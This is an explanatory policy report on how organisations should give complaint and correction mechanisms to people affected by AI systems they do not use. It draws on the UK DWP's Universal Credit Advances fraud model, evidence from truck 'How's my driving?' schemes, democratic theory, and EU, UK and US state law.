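# Feedback Mechanisms for People Affected by AI Systems They Do Not Use

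## People affected by AI systems they do not use

A feedback mechanism lets people affected by an AI system contact the organisation behind it and get a response. It includes notice that the system exists, a channel for contact (such as a web form, telephone line or postal address), a person who reviews complaints, the power to correct mistakes, and a way to learn from them. Firms that sell AI products generally offer their customers such a mechanism, but many of the people affected by AI systems are not customers. An affected third party is a person or group that is affected by a system's output or action but neither operates the system nor asked for its use. Examples include benefit claimants whom software scores for fraud risk and pedestrians who share the road with driverless cars.

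### A request for an advance

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment arrives can ask for an advance from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, and repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, worth £0.8 billion in total, or somewhat under £600 each on average.

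A machine learning model screens these requests for fraud. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, dates its use to May 2022. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains the procedure. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past advances. The model uses characteristics of the claim to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Requests classed as high risk go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance before any money is paid. The employee does not see the score or learn that the model referred the request. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against reviewers' bias.

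An employee therefore makes every decision to refuse. In October 2026 the department told an MP in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The Advances model instead flags requests for staff to check.

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The deployer puts it to use and decides where and on whom. DWP is both, since its record lists no outside supplier, though elsewhere a company often builds the software and a council or an employer deploys it. A user operates the system or asks for its output, which at DWP means the risk and intelligence team that owns the model. The caseworker is hard to classify because she acts on the model's output every day without knowing which files came from it. The claimant is the affected third party because, although she uses the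 Universal Credit service and asked for an advance, she did not ask for a fraud score.

Claimants cannot easily see most of the model's effects on them. DWP typically pays on the same day if no fraud control flags a request, and a day later if the model flags it and an employee then approves it. Other fraud controls cause the same delay, so a claimant who noticed a delay could not tell whether the model was the cause. Refusals are more serious and much rarer. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs that staff had refused about 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them. DWP withholds figures on the scale of the model's use, so the total number of requests it flagged is not public.

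The burden falls more heavily on some groups than others. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, found that the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. Staff refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups, so a request from a non-UK national was more than twice as likely to face a check that ended in approval. Claimants aged 55 to 65 fared worse on this measure. The model flagged their requests 2.8 times as often as those from claimants aged 35 to 44, and the share of flagged requests that staff refused was only 0.58 times as large.

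More claimants may soon be in the same position. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial, under way in November 2026, of a model that helps choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. Staff again make the decisions.

### Five kinds of affected third party

Claimants are one of several kinds of affected third party, and the kind a person belongs to determines what she can notice and what she would want put right.

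- People about whom someone makes a decision, like the claimant who asks for an advance. They usually learn the outcome, if not how the organisation reached it.
- Bystanders in physical space, such as a pedestrian at a crossing as a driverless car approaches. The encounter may last a few seconds and leave the pedestrian with no paperwork at all.
- People depicted or described in generated content, for instance a teacher whose face someone has put into a fabricated image. She may find out from a pupil, weeks later.
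- Recipients of an agent's messages or actions. A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, and the owner of a small website may find that one has been filling in her booking form. Agents bring special difficulties, because the recipient often cannot tell who sent them.
- Communities that bear diffuse effects, such as a neighbourhood that police patrol more heavily because software forecasts crime there. No single resident can point to the act that harmed him.

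One person can belong to more than one of these groups. A Polish claimant whose advance arrives a day late is the subject of a decision and also one of the non-UK nationals whom the model flags at more than twice the usual rate. She could in principle see the delay on her bank statement, but finding the disparity requires comparing many files, which she has no means of doing.

### Why ordinary product feedback misses them

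Software companies regularly hear from their customers, who click a thumbs-down, write to support, leave bad reviews, and cancel if nothing improves. None of this works for the claimant, because she has no account with the fraud model and cannot rate its output. If she complained to the caseworker who handled her request, the caseworker would not know that a model was involved either.

Affected people often don't know that they have anything to complain about. DWP's general privacy policy, which covers all the personal data it holds, tells claimants that AI is one method it may use to process their information, but a claimant who read it closely would not learn that AI had flagged her own request. Outsiders got their first detailed view of the disparities from an internal analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports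 that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules. DWP has since published a good deal more, including the record of how the tool works, but with 17 fields redacted, as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP says the missing details could help fraudsters. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people cannot exercise their rights unless they know when such a tool has played a part in a decision about them.

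A dissatisfied customer who cancels a subscription stops being affected, and the company sees the loss in its revenue. The claimant, however, can avoid the model only by going without the advance, and a pedestrian would have to stay off the street. The organisation might not notice that anything was wrong in either case, so it does not face the pressure that customers create by leaving.

### What an outsider may receive

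An organisation can respond to an affected third party in four ways, each requiring more of it than the last. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the differences, a 58-year-old claimant asks for an advance to pay her rent, and an AI model flags the request. The employee who checks it declines it because her file shows an earlier advance that had not been repaid. That advance went to another woman with the same name.

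A report is information about a problem. The sender need not follow it up, and it need not lead to a ruling. For example, the claimant tells DWP that the earlier advance was not hers, and DWP may do no more than log the message. DWP already takes reports of suspected benefit fraud this way, through a public form. Schofield explains that DWP acknowledges each report and tells the sender they will not hear the outcome. The department says it generally has no lawful basis for giving such details to a third party, though Schofield promised to explore what might be possible. Reports are more useful when they include an action identifier, a reference that lets an outsider point to one particular act of a system and lets the operator find its record. For a refused advance, this could be a number in the refusal notice that links to the records of both the model's referral and the employee's decision.

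A correction is a change to a wrong fact, output or action. DWP can correct the fact by removing the other woman's advance from the claimant's file, the output by withdrawing the flag, and the action by reversing the refusal. These are separate changes, so correcting the file does little to help the claimant pay the rent unless DWP also reverses the refusal.

Contestation is a challenge to an output or action that obliges someone to reconsider it and give reasons. Drawing on earlier work by Lyons and colleagues, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) lists the parts of a working procedure: the decision itself, notice of the decision, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and a review. An explanation alone is not enough, because the claimant may understand why DWP refused her and still have nobody to tell that the reason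 is false.

DWP states that people can appeal against payment decisions in the ordinary way, "with no distinct process for the model". The claimant can therefore challenge the refusal, and a second official may well overturn it after discovering the mix-up over names. But her appeal could succeed without anyone examining whether the flag was justified. A claimant whose request was flagged by the model and approved by an employee a day later has no refusal to appeal against.

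She can also ask again, since DWP lets people make a new request after a refusal. Computer scientists call this kind of second attempt recourse, and *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) distinguishes it sharply from contestation. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct and leaves the person to come back with different inputs, which a claimant with an error on her file does not have. The study drew on interviews about access to land in rural India and affordable housing in the urban United States. It found that people needed clear information to contest decisions, but that information alone was not enough. They relied on charity workers, lawyers and others who stayed with the case. None of the services in the study used algorithms, so the finding concerns how hard it is to challenge a public body even before software makes the decision more obscure.

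A remedy repairs a harm through restoration, compensation, an apology or a guarantee against repetition. For this claimant, DWP might pay the advance immediately, cover her landlord's charge for late rent, and change how it matches names. DWP committed to something like the last of these after the fairness assessment, when it said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The retraining will benefit future claimants if it works, but it offers nothing to the people the model has already delayed, and DWP decided on it because of its own statistics rather than anyone's complaint.

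The order runs from what demands least of the organisation to what demands most, but people do not have to follow it step by step. For example, a clerk may correct a file that nobody has contested, and an organisation can pay compensation without ever explaining what went wrong.

Three similar practices serve different purposes. User ratings gather opinions from people who chose a product, and nobody owes those people an individual answer. Outside audits examine a system as a whole and do not change the outcomes of individual cases. Staff whistleblowing exposes wrongdoing from inside the organisation. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* counts whistleblowing as a form of contestation, but it depends on an insider who knows about the wrongdoing and is willing to take the risk of reporting it.

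The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into whether the Advances model discriminated by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After seeing classified material from DWP, the IMA was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the higher flagging rate for non-UK nationals, because other features of a claim can correlate with nationality. The IMA's assurance may be well founded, but it would not correct individual errors, such as the one affecting the woman who has somebody else's advance on her file and is waiting for her money.

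### Three questions for the organisation

An organisation that builds or runs an AI system must first decide when it owes a feedback mechanism to people who are affected by the system but don't use it. If the developer and the deployer are different organisations, they must also settle which of them owes it. Part of the question is who has standing, meaning recognition as someone entitled to complain and receive an answer. A person whose claim was refused clearly has a case for standing, but it is less obvious who could speak for a neighbourhood. The law settles only some of these cases.

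Under the principle of proportionality, the effort put into a feedback mechanism should match the stakes for those affected. The stakes depend on how many people the system reaches and on the severity of the harm, judged by its gravity, its reach and how far anyone can undo it. They also depend on vulnerability, which is a condition that makes a person more likely to suffer harm, or to suffer it badly, or less able to complain about it. A one-day payment delay is trivial to someone with savings, but it can matter to people who ask for an advance on their first benefit payment, mostly because they need help with their bills.

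Whether the mechanism works is the hardest of the three questions for an organisation to answer from inside, because a lack of complaints can mean that nothing is going wrong or that nobody has found the form. Two measures help to distinguish these cases. The take-up rate is the share of wrongly affected people who use the mechanism, and the overturn rate is the share of reviewed complaints in which the organisation changes its original output or action. An organisation can easily count its overturned decisions, but to know its take-up rate it must first find out how many people it has wronged, including those who never got in touch.

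## Deciding whether a mechanism is owed, and by whom

Outsiders can tell an organisation about mistakes it would otherwise miss, and their complaints can create consequences for making them. They may also be owed a hearing, whatever the organisation's error rate, because they cannot avoid the system or because it gives somebody power over them. Each of these four arguments faces a serious objection, and the objections help show the limits of the duty.

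### Outsiders see errors the operator cannot

Some errors can be found only with facts that the affected person knows. The claimant with another woman's advance on her file knew that she had never received the money, and a pedestrian knows that she had to jump back from the kerb. The operator could have learned these facts by testing the system beforehand only at great expense, if at all, but it could act on them if it knew. An organisation that acts on people should take reasonable steps to find its mistakes, so it should give those people a way to pass on what they know.

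Strahilevitz makes this argument about roads in *"How's My Driving?" for Everyone (and Everything?)* (2006). Motorists constantly judge each other's driving, but almost nobody collects the judgements. He cites an experiment by Andrew McGarva and Michelle Steiner in which a confederate pulled up behind volunteers at a stop sign and honked. Three-quarters of the volunteers said something negative about the honking driver, though the only other person in the car was a researcher.

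Reports from outsiders may be unreliable. People lose their tempers, misread number plates and bear grudges, and an operator that has to check every message may learn less than it would by spending the money on its own tests. Strahilevitz would give each report little weight and look for patterns, much as eBay does with ratings of its sellers. That works for a truck driver whom hundreds of people see, but not for the claimant, because only one person knows about her advance and there is nothing to average. Somebody has to check the fact, though this may be quick once she has pointed it out.

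Outsiders cannot see some errors, such as the higher flagging rate for non-UK nationals, so a complaints form would probably never reveal them.

### The evidence from trucks

The best evidence that strangers' reports are worth having comes from the "How's my driving?" stickers on American commercial vehicles. A motorist who sees bad driving calls the number on the sticker, and a call centre passes the details to the fleet's operator. The operator usually investigates, keeps a tally for each driver, gives extra training and penalises repeat offenders where it sees fit. Strahilevitz collected the results five insurers reported after fleets joined such programmes.

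| Insurer | Fleets studied | Change in accidents | Change in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 11 fleets, 445 trucks | −22% | Crash costs −52% |
| Reliance | Not given | Not given | Crash costs −35% |
| Fireman's Fund | Not given | −20% | Not given |
| John Deere Transportation | 63 companies | −33% | Claims relative to premiums −45% |
| Great West Casualty | 78 companies | −53% | Claims relative to premiums −51% |

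Strahilevitz knew of no peer-reviewed study, and he got the John Deere and Great West figures from Driver's Alert, a company that sells the service. Fleets may have signed up after an unusually bad year, after which accidents would probably have fallen anyway, or while introducing other safety measures. Insurers may also have withheld disappointing results. But some insurers gave discounts to fleets that joined, which suggests that they trusted their own figures.

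The stickers could work by reminding drivers that people are watching, or by showing managers which drivers to retrain or dismiss. *Do How's My Driving Programs Really Work?* (Brown, 2006) gives some reason to favour the second explanation. The article, which relies on the head of a hotline company, describes a Fireman's Fund study of 30,000 vehicles in 200 fleets. Crashes fell by 22% on average, but by only about 3% in fleets that put on the stickers and did little else. The best results came from fleets that promptly talked to drivers about the reports. Those fleets were probably more careful in other ways too, so the gap overstates the effect of the conversations. Even so, the figures offer little support for using stickers when nobody follows up on the reports.

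Surprisingly few calls were enough. In 1998, the food distributor Sysco's 3,000 trucks prompted 435 reports, about one a year for every seven trucks. The calls were informative because bad driving is concentrated among a minority of drivers. In the Fireman's Fund study, about 80% of drivers never drew a complaint, and half of the rest drew only one.

The closest AI parallel is a driverless vehicle, which strangers can watch and identify just as they can a truck. But a sticker will not make software drive more carefully, so any benefit has to come from what the company does with the reports. A fleet manager can use complaints to deal with a handful of bad drivers, whereas cars running the same software share its faults, so one well-documented report could lead to a repair in all of them.

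The comparison is weaker for most other AI systems. A rejected tenant never sees her score being calculated. Strahilevitz limits his approach to settings where people broadly agree on what good behaviour is. Nearly everyone objects to tailgating, but there is no such agreement about what makes a score fair. Insurers also had a count of crashes that didn't depend on anyone calling, and few AI operators have an equivalent count of the people they have wronged. The truck studies make it plausible that a few reports from strangers can reduce harm if someone acts on them, but they can't be used to predict the size of the reduction in a benefits office.

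### People who cannot leave need a voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how an organisation learns that it is failing people when they leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Affected third parties can rarely leave on terms they could accept, so complaining is usually the only signal they can send. An organisation that has no way to receive complaints from them will tend to leave its mistakes in place.

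Customers may have little reason to leave a vendor on behalf of the people its system affects. A landlord whose screening company turns away good tenants could in principle switch to a rival, but he never finds out how those tenants would have behaved, and if ten people apply for every flat, the error costs him nothing.

Hirschman's own theory raises a harder problem, because he thought complaints work better when the people making them could also leave. A company that loses nothing when someone who doesn't use its system leaves may also lose nothing by ignoring her complaint. It might, for example, provide a complaints address that nobody is obliged to read.

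The argument therefore supports giving people who cannot leave more than a contact address. They also need something to replace the threat of leaving, such as a deadline for answering them or an outside body that can order an answer.

### Those subject to power should be able to contest it

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the philosopher Philip Pettit compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. He argues that elections give the people joint authorship of what government does, but a majority or a group of well-connected insiders can still push through measures that serve only themselves. Individuals therefore also need an editor's power to challenge a particular decision before an impartial forum, with some prospect of success. This power has effects even when nobody uses it, because writers take more care when they expect an editor to object.

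The argument is that people with power over others should use it only for reasons they could defend to those others. Elections cannot guarantee this in individual cases. A right to challenge decisions makes it more likely, so people subject to power should have that right.

Pettit was writing about governments. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) extends the idea to companies whose systems rank speech or filter job applicants, because the public experiences their power as close to that of a government. He calls for a "credible second look", meaning an accessible way to challenge a result, an impartial review on a fixed timetable, and a remedy.

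But companies, unlike governments, may pursue their own interests. Pettit's scheme depends on reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, openness about how officials apply them, and public trust in whoever hears the challenge. A landlord choosing between two tenants may have none of these. However, the argument can work under weaker conditions. A landlord who refuses an applicant because of an eviction may not owe her a flat or a public-spirited reason for preferring someone else, but she can fairly ask him to check that the eviction was hers.

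One answer to who may contest a decision comes from the all-affected principle, where many democratic theorists start. It gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. But almost any decision affects almost everyone a little. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, reasons that the principle would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that if a right to take part rests on people's interests, the right need not be equal.

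A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, would count only people bound by an authority's rules. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) examines this principle as a basis for the right to vote on laws. It would cover the benefit claimant but probably not the pedestrian, who is not under anyone's rules when a driverless car comes too close.

These disputes are mostly about votes, whereas a feedback mechanism offers a hearing. Hearing one more person does not dilute anyone else's hearing the way adding a voter dilutes each vote. People also don't all need the same treatment. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* discusses a version of the principle in which each person's influence is proportional to her stake. On that model, a person who lost a home could receive a full review, while someone who received one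 stray email could simply report it.

### Complaints can make operators bear the costs

A screening company saves money by checking less, while the tenants it wrongly rejects pay hotel bills and spend weeks searching for housing. Because the company doesn't bear these losses, it will tolerate more errors than it would if it had to pay for them. If its staff must investigate and answer complaints, errors cost the company more, so it has more reason to prevent them.

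The company could instead discourage complaints, though, which is cheaper. Even if it doesn't, the amount it pays depends on who has the time and confidence to complain, which may bear little relation to the harm. Fines and damages would make it pay for the harm more directly.

A legal claim depends on proving harm, which can be difficult for the person affected. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026), a paper for the digital rights group Masaar, points out that rejected applicants often do not know whether anyone read their application, while the organisation that built or bought the tool keeps the evidence. A complaint process that requires the organisation to give reasons can provide evidence for a later legal claim.

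According to Brown, most insurers paid for smaller truck fleets' hotlines. They had a motive, since they also paid for the crashes. Strahilevitz proposed extending the scheme to every car. Motorists would award or deduct points, and owners would periodically receive a bill or a cheque based on them. A complaint about an AI system usually doesn't carry a financial reward or penalty, so it will change the operator's incentives only if the operator has to answer it or if ignoring it leads to something worse.

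### Reasons to do without a mechanism

Sometimes an existing court or regulator is clearly the right place to go. Rana describes the case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against iTutorGroup, alleging that the company's hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000 and agreed to training, a new policy and continued monitoring, which is probably more than a complaints form would have achieved.

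That rule was unusually crude, however, and a regulator cannot bring a case over every mismatched name. Formal procedures also burden the people who use them. Strahilevitz gives the example of civilian boards that investigate complaints against police officers. Complainants often have to attend an interview and let the officer learn who they are. He would keep the boards and add an easy way to comment on officers, so that supervisors could look for trends. The existence of a court is a good reason to forgo a mechanism only if the affected person can reach the court and get a useful answer in time.

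A second objection is that feedback mechanisms shift the work of finding errors onto the victims. Callers to the truck hotlines gave up their time, paid for the call and ran some risk of crashing while they dialled, with no material reward. An AI company could release a poorly tested system and wait for the people it harms to describe the faults. This is a good objection to relying on complaints, and operators should not leave outsiders to find faults that ordinary testing would reveal. When a complaint exposes a fault, the operator should search its records for others in the same position instead of waiting for each of them to write.

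Company-run justice may also displace public justice. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that a corporation can adopt fair procedures without gaining the authority that comes from the consent of the governed. He also draws on Lauren Edelman's work on how organisations win deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice. If a judge treats an internal appeal as good enough, the complainant may be worse off than if the company had offered nothing.

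A company should not make people give up their right to sue in exchange for using its mechanism. Abiri proposes letting people take unresolved complaints to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator, and having organisations publish a register of appeals and their outcomes. Even then, a private settlement does not produce a ruling that binds the next company.

### A threshold test

These arguments and objections suggest four conditions. An organisation owes outsiders a feedback mechanism when all of them hold.

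1. The system has a real effect on affected third parties. A remote or trivial effect is not enough, or everyone would have a claim against everyone.
2. They know something the operator does not, or they are entitled to something it has not given them, such as reasons or a fresh decision.
3. Someone can still correct the act, make good the harm or prevent a recurrence.
4. No existing forum is adequate. An adequate forum is one that the affected person can reach, that answers in time to matter, and that can change the result.

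The test settles only whether the organisation owes anything at all. How much it owes is a matter of proportionality.

Whether a mechanism is owed can vary within a single system, such as a spam filter. The affected third party is the sender, and one newsletter in a junk folder hardly matters to her. It matters far more to a clinic if all its appointment reminders disappear. The clinic knows that the messages are genuine, the mail provider can unblock it, and no court would deal with the matter before the appointments had passed. The provider therefore owes regular senders a way to report wrongful blocking, but it need not investigate each lost message.

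A weather model may affect millions of people without meeting the test for a feedback mechanism. A farmer who lost his hay to unexpected rain has a real grievance, but the forecaster usually knows about the rain already from gauges and radar, and the forecast was not a decision about him. A mechanism is owed in a valley without gauges, where residents may be the only ones who know that a flood warning came too late. And if an insurer uses the model to reject the farmer's claim, he should be able to challenge the insurer's decision, including the rainfall figure it relied on.

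The tenant-screening score passes easily. The applicant may lose a home, she knows that the eviction on her record belongs to someone else, and a correction will help with her next application even if this flat is gone. The fourth condition needs the most care. If she already has a legal right to dispute the record through a procedure that works quickly enough, the company does not need to build a second one. A lawsuit that ends a year after another tenant has moved in would not be adequate.

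The operator of an agent that emails a stranger one polite enquiry probably doesn't owe the recipient a feedback mechanism, since the recipient can delete the message. The case is stronger if the agent writes to thousands of people, or sends a supplier an order that nobody meant to place. The operator may see only that the message went out, while the supplier knows that it makes no sense. Blocking the address won't help the next recipient or recover goods the supplier has already shipped. The operator should give her a way to report the message, stop further ones and dispute the order.

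Sometimes no individual can satisfy the second condition, as with residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood who each see only their own street. A residents' association or a charity that gathers their experiences may know something that none of them knows alone. In Pettit's account of democracy, campaign groups similarly raise challenges on behalf of their supporters. An organisation should therefore recognise the standing of a group that can show whom it speaks for and what it has found, without requiring it to produce one fully documented victim.

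### Dividing the duty

It is clear who should answer for DWP's fraud model, but other systems involve more parties. Suppose a software company develops a tenant-screening model, a screening company runs it on court records from a data supplier, and landlords order scores. If an applicant's score includes someone else's eviction, the fault could lie in the records, the model's name matching, or the screening company's failure to check.

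*From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop, discusses this as the "many hands" problem. It asks who has to address a challenge when a chain of organisations produced the result, but leaves the question open. Rana partly answers it by proposing that a company should bear more responsibility if it shapes how the system is built, what data goes in and which firms it deals with. The same applies if it could have predicted or reduced the harm, or if it alone holds the evidence. A company could not escape responsibility by calling itself an intermediary. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but an applicant who has just lost a flat also needs to know which organisation to contact.

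It helps to divide the work of handling a complaint by what each party can do. The landlord is the only party the applicant can identify, so he should tell her who supplied the score and pass on any complaint she makes. He can also reconsider his refusal. The screening company can correct her record and issue a new score, so it should review the complaint and answer her. The developer can change how the model matches names, so it should accept reports from the screening company, look for the same fault elsewhere and say what it has fixed.

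If there is doubt about who is responsible, the deployer should answer for the whole process. It chose to use the system on these people, it normally holds the record of what happened, and it has contracts with the parties on either side. It can use those contracts to secure the developer's logs and help before anything goes wrong. Without the logs and help, it may promise reviews that it cannot carry out.

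Small deployers will object that they cannot afford a feedback mechanism. A housing association with forty flats that runs screening software, for example, has no complaints department. The software's developer could reasonably host one channel for all its clients, but it could not offer anyone a flat, so the housing association would still need a named person with the power to reverse a refusal.

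The developer needs its own channel when an outsider recognises the product but cannot find out who is using it, or when the same fault appears under many deployers that each see only a few cases. What the developer can do with a report depends on how it distributes the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can change the system for everyone. If it has published the model for download, it can warn people and fix the next version, but only the deployers can change the copies already in use.

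In the case of the emailing agent, either the user or the company that operates the agent might owe the recipient a feedback mechanism. The user, who told the agent to find a supplier, can cancel the order and apologise, but he can hardly run a complaints service, and the recipient may not know he exists. The company can trace the message to him and stop further messages. It should therefore put a working contact in every message, forward complaints to the user when he can resolve them, and handle them itself when he does not.

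## What the law already requires

None of the main AI and data protection laws in the EU, the UK and the United States gives every affected third party a right to complain to the organisation behind a system, but lawmakers have created narrower rights. How useful each right is to a particular person depends on who can exercise it, what triggers it, what the person gets and by when.

Many of the legal requirements are new. Since the start of 2025, the UK has rewritten its rules on automated decisions, the EU has postponed part of its AI Act and added a ban to it, and Colorado has replaced an AI law that never took effect. American platforms now have to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

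Most of these laws help people who are the subject of a decision, like the woman whose advance DWP refused. They do less for a pedestrian, for a supplier who gets an unwanted order from a software agent, or for a neighbourhood that police patrol heavily. The biggest exception concerns people depicted in intimate images.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: an organisation must have made a decision about someone, no person may have had a meaningful part in it, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender whose software refuses an online credit application meets all three.

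Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must respond to a request within one month, but can take two more months if the request is complicated.

The condition about human involvement excludes many AI systems, because organisations often have an employee sign off the result. European data protection authorities tried to limit this in guidance from 2017, which requires the involvement to be meaningful rather than token. Article 22 still covers a decision if the employee approves every score, but not if she really considers the file, even if a model chose which files she would see.

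In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A rejected tenant in the EU may therefore have rights against the screening company, even if the landlord made the final choice. In February 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to explain. Three months later an Austrian court followed this ruling and ordered a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks.

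The UK loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

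These safeguards probably would not help the woman refused an advance. A DWP employee made the decision without seeing the model's score, so the department can argue that the human involvement was real. Hiding the score is a sensible protection against bias, but it makes it harder to argue that software decided the claim. She can still use the ordinary benefits appeal. A claimant whose money arrived a day late has even less to rely on, since a one-day delay is unlikely to count as a significant decision.

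### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act partly closes this gap because it covers software that helps a person decide. Its main protections apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these, including systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The list does not name private renting, so a tenant-screening tool counts only if it amounts to a check on creditworthiness.

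Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person subject to such a decision ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision rests on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline for the explanation. It also does not require the deployer to reconsider anything, so a person who learns that her file is wrong must use another law to get it corrected.

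Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a feedback mechanism. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They have to identify the groups it is likely to affect and describe what they will do if harm occurs, including their arrangements for complaints. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer need not carry out an assessment. Deployers must report the results of the assessment to the regulator, but Article 27 gives affected people no right to use the complaint arrangements described in the assessment.

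Neither of the two deployer duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the new timetable, under which the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, including Articles 26 and 27, start on 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. That date comes from the Act's transitional provisions for systems already on the market.

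Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on paper people have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system falls within Article 86 until then, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule. Applicants may not know to ask for an explanation, because deployers do not yet have to tell them AI is being used.

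### Colorado and California

Two American states will start enforcing rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is the broader of the two, covering software that has more than a trivial influence on decisions about education, jobs, homes, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. State residents have standing, and so does anyone else when a business evaluates their access to one of these things in Colorado.

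The deployer must give notice before it uses the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. People gain stronger rights after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal, a cut in a service or much worse terms. The deployer then has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and to explain how the person can learn more, including the product's name and developer. The person can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

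The statute requires a human reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not to default to the software's output. That would give the tenant with somebody else's eviction on her record a real review of her case. However, the statute sets no deadline for finishing the review, and an employer that rejected two thousand applicants might say that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable. The tenant can have the eviction removed because the right to correction covers facts, but that right does not extend to scores, predictions or opinions.

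The law also excludes content moderation and spam filtering, so it does not help a clinic whose appointment reminders go to junk folders. It excludes activities related to fraud prevention too, so a Colorado agency with a model like DWP's might not owe claimants an explanation. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether this exclusion covers all fraud controls or only those that another law requires.

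Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation before he sues. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. For the 2026–27 financial year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement it, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the department is unlikely to look into many individual complaints, so most people will depend on deployers complying voluntarily.

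The details are still in dispute. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and his department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The department has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, and Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind it later. The privacy group EPIC and two partner organisations asked for stronger rules.

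Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, shows what the draft could leave out. A rejected applicant cannot do much with an employer's statement that it considered "employment information". If the employer tells her that its records show four months of relevant experience and that it required twelve, she can check whether the record is wrong or the employer misapplied its rule. Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, which would matter a good deal to someone about to lose a flat.

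A lawsuit could delay the whole law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI was pending. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the two states dated 20 November, still listed 1 January as the start date.

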